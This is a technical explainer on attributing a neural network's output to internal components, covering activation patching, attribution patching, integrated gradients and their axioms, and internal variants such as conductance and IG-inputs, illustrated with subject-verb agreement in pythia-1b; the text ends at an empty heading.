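# Integrated gradients inside neural networks as a proxy for causal effect

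## How a component's causal effect is measured and approximated

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a change in a neural network's output among the quantities that produced it. Researchers usually apply it to inputs, to find which pixels or words mattered for a prediction. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, they also apply it to values inside the network. There it takes less compute than the experiment it replaces, in which a researcher changes one internal value, lets the rest of the network recompute, and records how the output changes. To judge it as a substitute, we need a precise description of that experiment and of the simpler gradient estimate that preceded integrated gradients.

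A transformer language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function then normalises the logits into probabilities. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can score or replace, such as a neuron, the output of a whole layer, or an attention head, which moves information from one token position to another. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. The same neuron at two token positions usually counts as two components.

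Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies it in pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers and eight attention heads per layer. "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Both prompts have five tokens, so their positions line up, and they differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The clean run is the model's computation on the first prompt, and the counterfactual run is its computation on the second.

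The experiment also needs a metric, a single number computed from the output. Here the metric is log P("is") − log P("are"), which equals the difference between the two logits because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Yao and colleagues averaged the metric over 192 such pairs and obtained +3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the counterfactual prompts, the metric was −3.48.

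This subtraction doesn't work in some languages, because both subjects can take the same verb form. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares agreement across languages, includes such pairs. For those, the metric instead measures how strongly the network predicts the shared form after each subject.

### The interchange effect and its two directions

The researcher runs the network on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the other prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the stored value. The network then recomputes every later component that depends on the overwritten one. The resulting change in the metric is the interchange effect, and the procedure is widely known as activation patching.

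Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the counterfactual prompt, a(x) for the component's activation on x, and m(x | a ← v) for the metric when the network runs on x with the component set to v. The experiment then has two directions:

removal effect = m(x) − m(x | a ← a(x′))

restoration effect = m(x′ | a ← a(x)) − m(x′)

The removal effect is how much the metric falls when one activation in the clean run is replaced with its counterfactual value. The restoration effect is how much the metric rises when one activation in the counterfactual run is replaced with its clean value. These two kinds of patching are also called noising and denoising, respectively. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) used restoration to look for agreement components in Gemma 2B. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used removal, with "The teacher"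 as the clean prompt and "The teachers" as the counterfactual. Sign conventions differ, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures log P("are") − log P("is") and subtracts the unpatched value from the patched one, so a component that supports the singular verb still receives a positive number.

A component's removal and restoration effects can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose components A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, and the metric is 1 only when both are 1 (an AND gate). Setting A to 0 in the clean run changes the metric from 1 to 0, so the removal effect is 1. Setting A to 1 in the counterfactual run leaves B and the metric at 0, so the restoration effect is 0. If the metric is instead 1 when either component is 1 (an OR gate), A's removal effect is 0, because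 B keeps the metric at 1, and its restoration effect is 1.

Both patterns occur in real transformers. Some networks contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails, so the two together act roughly like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the removal effect would reflect only about 30% of it.

A component's measured effect also depends on its depth. In their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Removal shows an effect for the head, the neuron and the word embeddings. Restoration shows an effect only for the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of everything upstream. A large restoration effect may therefore reflect computation done by earlier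 components.

Researchers often use "necessary" for removal and "sufficient" for restoration, but Yao and colleagues insert the counterfactual value into the run on the original prompt and call the result sufficiency. Either label can apply in a symmetric pair because either prompt can serve as the clean one, so removing "singular" from one run is the same operation as restoring "plural" to it. The labels are not interchangeable when only one prompt in the pair exhibits the behaviour.

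### The replacement value is part of the question

The counterfactual activation is only one possible replacement. Researchers also use the component's mean over a dataset, or zero. Yao and colleagues applied two of these to the same head, the one they label L13 H7, which carries most of the number information to the position where the model predicts the verb:

| Value given to the head | Metric | Loss from +3.48 |
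|---|---|---|
| Its own (no change) | +3.48 | 0 |
| Dataset mean | +1.15 | 2.33 |
| Counterfactual value | −1.25 | 4.73 |

With the mean in place, the head no longer distinguishes singular from plural, but the model still favours the correct verb through other routes. With the counterfactual value, the head transmits the wrong number and the model favours the wrong verb. The second loss is about twice the first, which is roughly what we would expect if the metric responded linearly to this head, because the dataset had equal numbers of singular and plural subjects and its mean should lie about midway between the two values. The first loss measures the effect of making the head uninformative about number, and the second measures the effect of making it wrong, so neither is the head's "true" effect.

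The distinction also affects how one reads a recovery percentage. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that in a symmetric pair the metric runs from −x to +x, so an intervention that wipes out the output logits brings the metric to zero and scores as a 50% restoration, even though it does nothing to produce the right answer.

The crudest option is to replace the activation with zero. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning in general, and that this type of replacement tends to push the network further from states it reaches on real inputs. But zero requires no second prompt, so Marks and colleagues fall back on it when they have only a single input. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, also uses it only in that situation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) restricts its definition to values that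 the component takes on some reference prompt, which excludes both zero and the mean.

Even when the replacement value comes from a counterfactual prompt, the choice of that prompt determines what the experiment can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while substituting activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that handle the language. A component with the same activation in both runs has an interchange effect of exactly zero, however much the network relies on it. In the agreement pair, this applies to every component at the first token, "The", because the model reads from left to right and the two prompts have not yet diverged. It also applies to any component that encodes only that a verb should come next.

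### The cost of measuring, and a first-order estimate

Measuring each interchange effect requires its own forward pass, a run of the network from input to output. One pass takes little compute, but a network has many components. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers, or 655,360 neuron activations on a five-token prompt. Measuring all of them on the 400 pairs Yao and colleagues used to search for their circuit would take about 262 million forward passes. Kramár and colleagues put the count for a single 1,024-token prompt in the much larger Chinchilla 70B at 2.7 billion.

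Attribution patching avoids this sweep. Nanda developed it at Anthropic in early 2022, though Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying approximation to work from 2016 and 2017. The derivation is short. Treat m(x | a ← v) as a function of v alone, with the prompt and the weights constant. At v = a(x) the function equals the ordinary clean metric m(x). A first-order Taylor expansion around that point gives

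m(x | a ← a(x′)) ≈ m(x) + (a(x′) − a(x)) · g(x),

where g(x) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the component's activation in the clean run: the rate at which the metric changes as the activation moves slightly. For a vector activation the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up. Substituting this into the definition of the removal effect leaves

removal effect ≈ (a(x) − a(x′)) · g(x),

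and the same expansion around the counterfactual run gives

restoration effect ≈ (a(x) − a(x′)) · g(x′).

The activation difference is the same in both estimates. Only the run that supplies the gradient changes.

Attribution patching is faster than direct measurement because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients in training. One backward pass from the metric computes its gradient with respect to every activation in the network. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activation differences. Two forward passes and one backward pass, followed by multiplication and addition, are therefore enough to score every component for a prompt pair. For the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, direct measurement takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent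 of four, and Nanda calculates a speed-up of about 30,000 times.

The estimate can be exact even when components interact. The AND gate above can be written as the product A × B. Its gradient with respect to A is B, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, so the two estimates are 1 and 0, exactly the measured effects. With B constant, the product is linear in A, so a first-order expansion has no error. Errors come from curvature, because the gradient at one end of the change may differ from the gradient along the rest of it.

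The choice of metric can make attribution patching fail completely. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn against using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unpatched run is at the minimum. The gradient there is zero, so attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

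### Saturation

A more common failure occurs where a function flattens out. Suppose a network's metric is the sigmoid of a single activation z, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and z is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The output falls from 0.99995 to 0.5, so the removal effect is about 0.5. But the sigmoid's slope at 10 is only 0.000045. Multiplying that slope by the activation difference of 10 gives an estimate of 0.00045, which is too small by a factor of about 1,100 and could lead a researcher to discard a component with a large effect.

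The slope at other points gives very different answers:

| Activation z | Output σ(z) | Slope at z | Slope × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 0.105 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The bottom row's estimate of the restoration effect is five times too large. The slope near z = 2.89 would give the correct effect, but finding that point requires already knowing the effect. Keeping the second-order term of the Taylor series helps little in this example, because the curve at 10 is almost straight as well as almost flat. The estimate rises only to about 0.0027.

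The sigmoid example applies to attention heads. In each head, a softmax sets how much weight each earlier token receives, and if only one token's score varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. A head that attends almost entirely to one token is therefore saturated, like the sigmoid at z = 10. Kramár and colleagues found many components in Pythia-12B that attribution patching ranked far too low, and many of these were inputs to attention whose replacement changed the attention weights substantially. Such misses are worse than overestimates because a researcher can measure the top-scoring components directly and discard those that do not matter, but will not check a component with a score near zero.

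For attention, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what follows it. A more general remedy is to average the gradient between the two activations instead of taking it at a single point. The sigmoid's average slope between z = 0 and z = 10 is 0.05, and multiplying that by the activation difference of 10 gives the measured effect, 0.5. This always works for a metric that depends smoothly on one number, because the average slope over an interval is the total change divided by the interval's length. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching in the small model Pythia-70M was accurate for most of the components they scored but underestimated effects in the first layer's neurons and in the early residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. They therefore took gradients at ten points between the clean and counterfactual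 activations, an approximation based on integrated gradients, and the estimates for those components improved significantly.

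## Integrated gradients and the completeness property

Integrated gradients (IG) extends the average-slope calculation from functions of one number to functions of many numbers that change together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it for a network's inputs. Economists already had the same formula, the Aumann–Shapley method, for dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants.

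Let F be a function of n numbers. Here x and x′ are lists of n numbers rather than prompts: x is the point whose output a researcher wants to explain, and x′ is the baseline, the point that serves as the comparison. IG gives coordinate i the share

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The first factor, x_i − x′_i, is how far coordinate i moves. The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to x. The partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i is the rate at which F changes when only coordinate i moves slightly, and the integral averages that rate over the whole line. The share is therefore the coordinate's change times this average rate, in the same units as F. The derivative at each point also depends on the values of the other coordinates.

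Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the one-variable function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the first-order estimate is therefore zero, while IG gives the full change of 1.

### Why the shares add up

Completeness is the property that the shares sum to F(x) − F(x′). To prove it for IG, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output a fraction α of the way along the line. This is a function of one number, with g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, its slope is

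g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one IG share per coordinate, so

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′).

If the two points differ in only one coordinate, that coordinate's share is the whole change and every other share is zero. A computer replaces the integral with a finite sum, so the equality holds only approximately.

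The proof holds when F has continuous derivatives, but many networks contain ReLUs, which are not differentiable at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of zero volume. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this assumption is too weak to guarantee completeness. For example, Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradient would be 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

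Their other example is max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This function is differentiable except on the line x₁ = x₂, which has no area, but the path lies entirely on that line, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere along it. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two conditions that exclude both cases. F must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Networks built from linear layers and ReLUs meet the first condition. Shifting the input slightly usually secures the second, but the direction of the shift can greatly affect the attributions. For the maximum, moving the endpoint to (1, 0.99) attributes the whole change in output to x₁, while moving it to (0.99, 1) attributes it all to x₂.

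### The same total, different shares

Nothing in the proof requires a straight line. Let γ(α) be any piecewise smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. A path method gives coordinate i the share

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(α)) × γ_i′(α) dα,

where γ_i′(α) is how fast coordinate i is moving at that point of the path. IG is the path method whose path is straight. The chain rule applies to every such path in the same way, so the total is always F(x) − F(x′) and depends only on the endpoints. The individual shares usually depend on the route.

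The product F = x₁ × x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the smallest useful example, and it is also the AND gate from the previous section. The slope of F in x₁ is x₂, and the slope in x₂ is x₁. On the straight path both coordinates equal α, so each input's share is the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. If x₁ moves first instead, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₁'s share is 0. When x₂ then moves, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ gets the entire change; moving x₂ first would swap the two shares.

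Lerma and Lucas illustrate this by drawing the path in the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis. x₁'s share is the area under the path, and x₂'s is the area above it. The two areas always fill the square, and a curved path can split it in any proportion.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
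| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Clockwise once round the square, then straight | 3/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The last path loops back to its starting point before going to the endpoint. Each clockwise circuit adds 1 to x₁'s share and subtracts 1 from x₂'s, so repeated circuits can make the shares arbitrarily large in magnitude without changing their total. Most of the literature therefore considers only monotone paths, on which no coordinate reverses direction. For this product, every monotone path gives two shares between 0 and 1.

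The choice of path does not affect the shares when the coordinates do not interact, that is, when F is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. For example, x₁ − x₂ has slopes of 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives shares of 1 and −1.

### Axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice of path with axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. Besides completeness, they asked for three others. Implementation invariance means two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical shares, even if they are built differently. The dummy axiom (which they call Sensitivity(b)) gives a share of zero to any coordinate that F does not depend on. Linearity means the shares for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate shares.

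Every path method satisfies all four, and the 2017 paper made two claims of uniqueness. The first, taken from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, was that only path methods satisfy them. The second was that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two coordinates are symmetric if swapping them never changes F. A symmetry-preserving method gives two such coordinates equal shares whenever they have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input.

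The same paper qualifies the first claim. Averaging the shares from several paths also satisfies the four axioms, and the Shapley–Shubik method averages over every order in which the coordinates can change one at a time. For min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller coordinate throughout the straight line, so IG gives it the whole change of 1. Under Shapley–Shubik, whichever coordinate changes second gets the credit in each order, so each coordinate gets 1/2 on average. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) therefore restated the result for weighted averages of path methods and noted that such averages can also preserve symmetry.

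The claim is false even in that form. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, traced the error to the move from economics to machine learning. In cost sharing, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but neither condition holds for a neural network.

One can see the gap by taking the IG shares and adding a correction c to the share of x₁ while subtracting it from the share of x₂, where

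c = (x₁ − x′₁) × (x₂ − x′₂) × ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ (x′).

The correction cancels in the sum, so completeness still holds. It is zero if F ignores either coordinate, it is linear in F, and it depends only on F, not on how a network computes it, so all four axioms hold. But for the product, the shares become 3/2 and −1/2, which no average of monotone paths can produce. A looping path could match those two numbers for this function, but no path of finite length can match the method on every function, because a fine ripple in F can have a large second derivative at the baseline while its slopes are tiny everywhere.

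Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no coordinate receive a negative share if F never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The product never decreases along such a path, so the share of −1/2 violates the axiom. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

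Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the second claim. Symmetry preservation constrains a method only when the two coordinates have equal values at the start and equal values at the end, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others. Their construction does this. Between (0, 0) and (1, 2), it follows the path (t², t² + t) as t goes from 0 to 1. For the product, the shares are then 7/6 and 5/6, whereas IG gives 1 and 1. The definition permits this modification, though they consider it artificial and see no reason to prefer it.

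*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced the failed argument with several valid ones. Each starts from a class of methods and adds requirements until only IG is left.

| Methods considered | Requirements that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Those that use a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
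| Those with linearity, completeness and non-decreasing positivity | Affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| Those with linearity, completeness and dummy | Symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods, for functions equal to their Taylor series | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the shares. It closes the loophole that Lerma and Lucas found, because measuring x₂ in units twice as large turns the problem from (0, 0) to (1, 2) into the problem from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two paths must be the same apart from the rescaling, and symmetry already forces the second to be straight, so the first must be straight too.

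Proportionality applies when F depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. Each input's share must then be proportional to its size, as when investors split a return that depends only on the total invested. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems more natural for investors than for network inputs. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if F's slope in one coordinate is nowhere greater than G's slope in another, the first coordinate's share per unit of movement in F cannot exceed the second's in G. For networks with ReLUs, the theorem also needs non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use derivatives.

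Under the rule for products of powers, IG with a zero baseline divides the change in x₁^a × x₂^b between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio of a to b. In x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, x₁ gets 100/101 of the change and x₂ gets 1/101, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives them half each. Whether the exponent should matter is a judgement about what a share should mean, which the theorem does not settle. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best method exists. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach the same view after surveying the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They find that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

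### The dispute over demanding completeness

Of all these axioms, completeness has drawn the most direct objection from interpretability researchers. Apollo Research's forum post *Interpretability* prompted the objection. The post defends IG as a way to score how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. Apollo wanted these scores to find modules, groups of features that interact mainly with one another.

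Their first argument is about normalisation. Scores with no fixed total have no natural scale, so it is unclear what a score of 0.3 means. Completeness sets the total to a known change in the output, so a score of 0.3 is 0.3 units of that change. In the discussion under the post, a defender said that scores without such a bound hardly deserve to be called attributions.

The second argument concerns the axes used to describe a layer's activation vector, which are often arbitrary. If the baseline is zero, the axes can be rotated until the activation lies along the first of them. All the other coordinates are then zero at both ends of the path, and Apollo Research holds that they should receive no attribution. IG satisfies this because those coordinates stay at zero along its straight path, but a bent path may violate it. In the product example, an activation of (1, 0) and a baseline of (0,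 0) both give an output of zero. The straight path gives both coordinates zero attribution, but a detour through (1/2, 1/2) gives them 1/4 and −1/4, even though the second coordinate ends where it began.

This is a good reason to prefer the straight path to a bent one, but the shares still depend on the axes. For the product between (0, 0) and (1, 1), IG gives 1/2 and 1/2 in the original axes, and 1 and 0 after a rotation of 45 degrees. Adding the coordinate requirement to the four original axioms also does not make IG unique, contrary to the post's claim. The post's proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem without the later repair, and the corrected shares above also meet the new requirement, since c is zero whenever x₂ does not change.

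The principal critic in the discussion tentatively argued that no sensible method can achieve completeness, and that the same is true of dividing up responsibility in human decisions. The critic also saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, which IG uses to compute every share.

The product shows why one might think so. Changing either x₁ or x₂ alone from 0 to 1 does nothing, while changing both raises the output by 1. A method that reported two individual effects of 0 and a joint effect of 1 would describe this fully, with the effect belonging to the pair. Completeness instead requires the effect to be divided between the two inputs. The answer of 1/2 each comes from a symmetry rule, not from any further fact about F.

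The normalisation argument is also weaker than it sounds, because completeness fixes only the signed sum of the shares, so large shares can cancel. For 1000x₁ − 1000x₂, the shares between (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1000 and −1000, although the output is the same at both points. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, observed such cancellation in a small network trained to separate two crescents of points. The output was nearly the same for all points well inside one crescent, but for some of them IG gave one coordinate a large positive share and the other a large negative share.

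Salek and Enguehard propose choosing a path that avoids steep regions of F, and they ask that the absolute values of the shares sum to the absolute change in output. No path can guarantee this sum. For example, if F = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs rise by 1, every path gives shares of 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2 even though the output has not changed. Completeness does bound each share when F never decreases between the endpoints and the method also satisfies non-decreasing positivity. The shares are then non-negative and sum to a fixed total, so none can exceed it, but few functions inside a network meet the condition on F.

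In the last step of its method, Apollo Research combined scores over a dataset, because on a single input the direction that mattered is always, trivially, the direction of the activation itself. To stop positive and negative scores from cancelling, the researchers squared them, added them up and took the square root. They acknowledge that the result no longer satisfies completeness, but they found it workable. An exact total may not be needed to rank interactions as strong or weak.

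The critics' best published support is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It applies to someone who uses attributions to predict how a model responds to changes near a given input, for instance whether raising one feature slightly would raise the output. If the attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is rich enough, as moderately sized neural networks are, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. A function of one variable shows the idea. Let F(x) = x, and let G rise from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then fall steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both functions change by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both, even though a small increase in x beyond 1 raises F and lowers G.

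The guarantee that fails covers the worst case over all models in the class, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across eight standard tabular and image datasets. They attribute these failures to both completeness and the reliance on a distant baseline, and recommend running the model many times on the changes of interest instead. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes, though it is unreliable for large ones.

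Their theorem is about changes near x, but an interchange experiment replaces an activation completely. In the example with F and G, setting x back to its baseline lowers the output by 1 in both cases, so the IG share of 1 correctly gives the effect of that change. This agreement is guaranteed only when only one coordinate differs from its baseline. In the product, setting either coordinate back to 0 removes the whole output of 1, but each coordinate's IG share is 1/2.

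## Four ways to apply integrated gradients to internal components

Integrated gradients assumes that every coordinate moves in a straight line at constant speed. A researcher can move a network's inputs this way, but the components inside need not follow. As the inputs change steadily, a neuron may stay at zero for most of the path and then rise sharply, or it may rise and then fall. To score such a neuron, we therefore have to decide what moves along the path. The 2017 paper did not cover internal components, and in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers have since produced many internal versions that need not satisfy the original axioms. They compare conductance, IG-inputs and IG-activations. A fourth way is to move one component alone, which gives the interchange effect itself.

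Let x and x′ now be the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts, the vectors that represent their tokens at the network's input. The blend x_α = x′ + α(x − x′) lies a fraction α of the way from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. The network can process this blend even though no word lies halfway between "keys" and "key". We write a(x_α) for a component's activation on the blend and g(x_α) for the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation.

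### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the path through the inputs and calculated how much of each input's attribution flows through a given neuron. The conductance of neuron a for input coordinate i is

Cond_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ g(x_α) × ∂a/∂x_i (x_α) dα.

The two derivatives come from the chain rule. ∂a/∂x_i is how fast the neuron's activation changes with input x_i, and g is how fast the metric changes with that activation. Summing Cond_i over all inputs gives the neuron's total conductance.

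This form takes a lot of computation because it needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Each backward pass gives the derivatives of only one neuron, so a layer of 8,192 neurons would need 8,192 passes at every step of the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation scaled poorly, so they limited one experiment to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed most of the cost with a short piece of algebra. The factor x_i − x′_i is the speed at which input i moves along the path. If we move the sum over inputs inside the integral, the terms that depend on i are

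Σ_i ∂a/∂x_i (x_α) × (x_i − x′_i),

which by the chain rule is the speed at which the neuron itself moves. Total conductance is therefore

Cond = ∫₀¹ g(x_α) × (d/dα) a(x_α) dα.

This is a path method of the kind described in the previous section, applied to the hidden layer instead of the input. The path is whatever curve the layer's activations trace out while the input moves in a straight line. With n steps, the computer approximates the integral by

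Σ_k g(x_{k/n}) × [a(x_{k/n}) − a(x_{(k−1)/n})], for k from 1 to n.

Each step multiplies the current gradient by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step. Scoring every component in the network takes only n backward passes, one per step.

The conductances of a layer's neurons sum to m(x) − m(x′) if the whole computation passes through that layer. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn state this condition explicitly by writing the network as two functions, one that computes the layer's activations and one that takes only those activations as input. The neurons of a single transformer layer don't meet the condition, because the residual stream carries information around them. For example, if y = x² and the metric is x + y, moving x from 0 to 1 raises the metric by 2. The conductance of y is 1, and the other 1 comes from the direct effect of x on the metric. The residual stream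 at a given depth does meet the condition if we include every token position.

Unlike the other methods, conductance also breaks down each neuron's score by input. If we arrange the values Cond_i in a grid, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron in such a layer, each row sums to that input's IG score and each column to that neuron's total conductance. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn used this breakdown to find the neurons responsible for part of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they scored the neurons of one convolutional layer using only the inputs in a box around one light, then set the top 1% of neurons to zero. The input attributions shifted from the right-hand light to the left-hand one, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead set the top 1% by total conductance to zero, the attributions scattered over a broad area and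 confidence fell to 0.939.

Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled internal version of IG, and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. It is still used elsewhere. For example, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies Shrikumar and colleagues' version to cross-encoders, models that read a search query and a document together and score how well they match.

### IG-inputs

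Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also interpolate the input embeddings, but they multiply at a different point. For a component a, the IG-inputs score is

(a(x) − a(x′)) × ∫₀¹ g(x_α) dα.

The integral is the average gradient over the input path, and the factor in front is the component's whole activation difference. Attribution patching has the same form as an older method for scoring inputs. IG had improved that method by averaging the gradient, and Hanna and colleagues arrived at the formula by making the same change to attribution patching.

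EAP-IG scores the connections between components. The score of a connection from u to a later component v is u's activation difference times the average gradient at v's input. In the transformer graph that EAP-IG uses, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The gradient at u's output is therefore the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds, so u's IG-inputs score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections.

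Like conductance, the method needs n backward passes for the whole network. Hanna and colleagues use n = 5. Unlike attribution patching, the method also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the gradient of the divergence on a blended prompt is generally not zero.

Arora and colleagues object that IG-inputs misspecifies the path integral, because it averages the gradients along the path and then multiplies by the component's total change. This is valid for an input that moves at constant speed, since its total change can be taken outside the integral. An internal component may move at an uneven speed, so each small change has to be multiplied by the gradient at that point before the products are summed.

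A network with one input x and one component y = x² shows what goes wrong. Let the metric be y², and let x run from 0 to 1. The metric then rises from 0 to 1, and all of this change should be attributed to y because nothing bypasses it. The gradient of the metric with respect to y is 2y = 2x², and y changes at a rate of 2x with respect to x.

- Conductance multiplies the two inside the integral. The integral of 2x² × 2x = 4x³ from 0 to 1 is 1.
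- IG-activations, described below, moves y itself at constant speed from 0 to 1. The average of 2y over that interval is 1, and y's change is 1, so the score is 1.
- IG-inputs averages 2x² over the input path, which gives 2/3, and multiplies by y's change of 1. The score is 2/3.

More steps do not help, because the exact integral is 2/3. y covers only a quarter of its distance by the time x reaches 1/2, and the rest in the second half of the path, where the gradient is much larger. IG-inputs gives the two halves equal weight.

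We can write the error exactly. A component's average speed over the path is its activation difference, so

conductance − IG-inputs = the covariance, over the path, of the component's gradient and its speed.

In the example, the covariance of 2x² and 2x is 1 − (2/3 × 1) = 1/3. The two methods agree if the component's speed or the gradient is constant, or if both vary but are uncorrelated. IG-inputs gives a lower score than conductance if the component moves fastest where the metric is most sensitive to it, and a higher score if it moves fastest where the metric is least sensitive. With y = √x and the same metric, for example, IG-inputs gives 4/3.

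The error can be much larger than a third. Suppose a ReLU neuron stays at zero for the first 90% of the path and then rises linearly to 1, and the metric is again the square of its activation. The gradient is zero for the first 90% of the path and averages 1 over the last 10%, so IG-inputs gives 0.1 although the metric changes by 1.

Arora and colleagues accept that IG-inputs approximates conductance reasonably well when the component moves at a fairly even speed, and they report that it scores better on average than IG-activations in the circuit benchmark. But the approximation error can change the order of components because the covariance differs between them, whereas a constant factor shared by all components would not affect which ones are chosen as most important. A layer's IG-inputs scores also have no fixed total.

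IG-inputs equals an earlier measure, internal influence, multiplied by the activation difference. Internal influence is the average gradient over the input path. Dhamdhere and colleagues used it as a comparison and showed that it can have the wrong sign. For example, if a neuron computes −x and the metric is the neuron's activation, raising x from 0 to 1 changes the metric by −1, but the internal influence is +1. Multiplying by the activation difference of −1 gives the correct score of −1.

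### IG-activations

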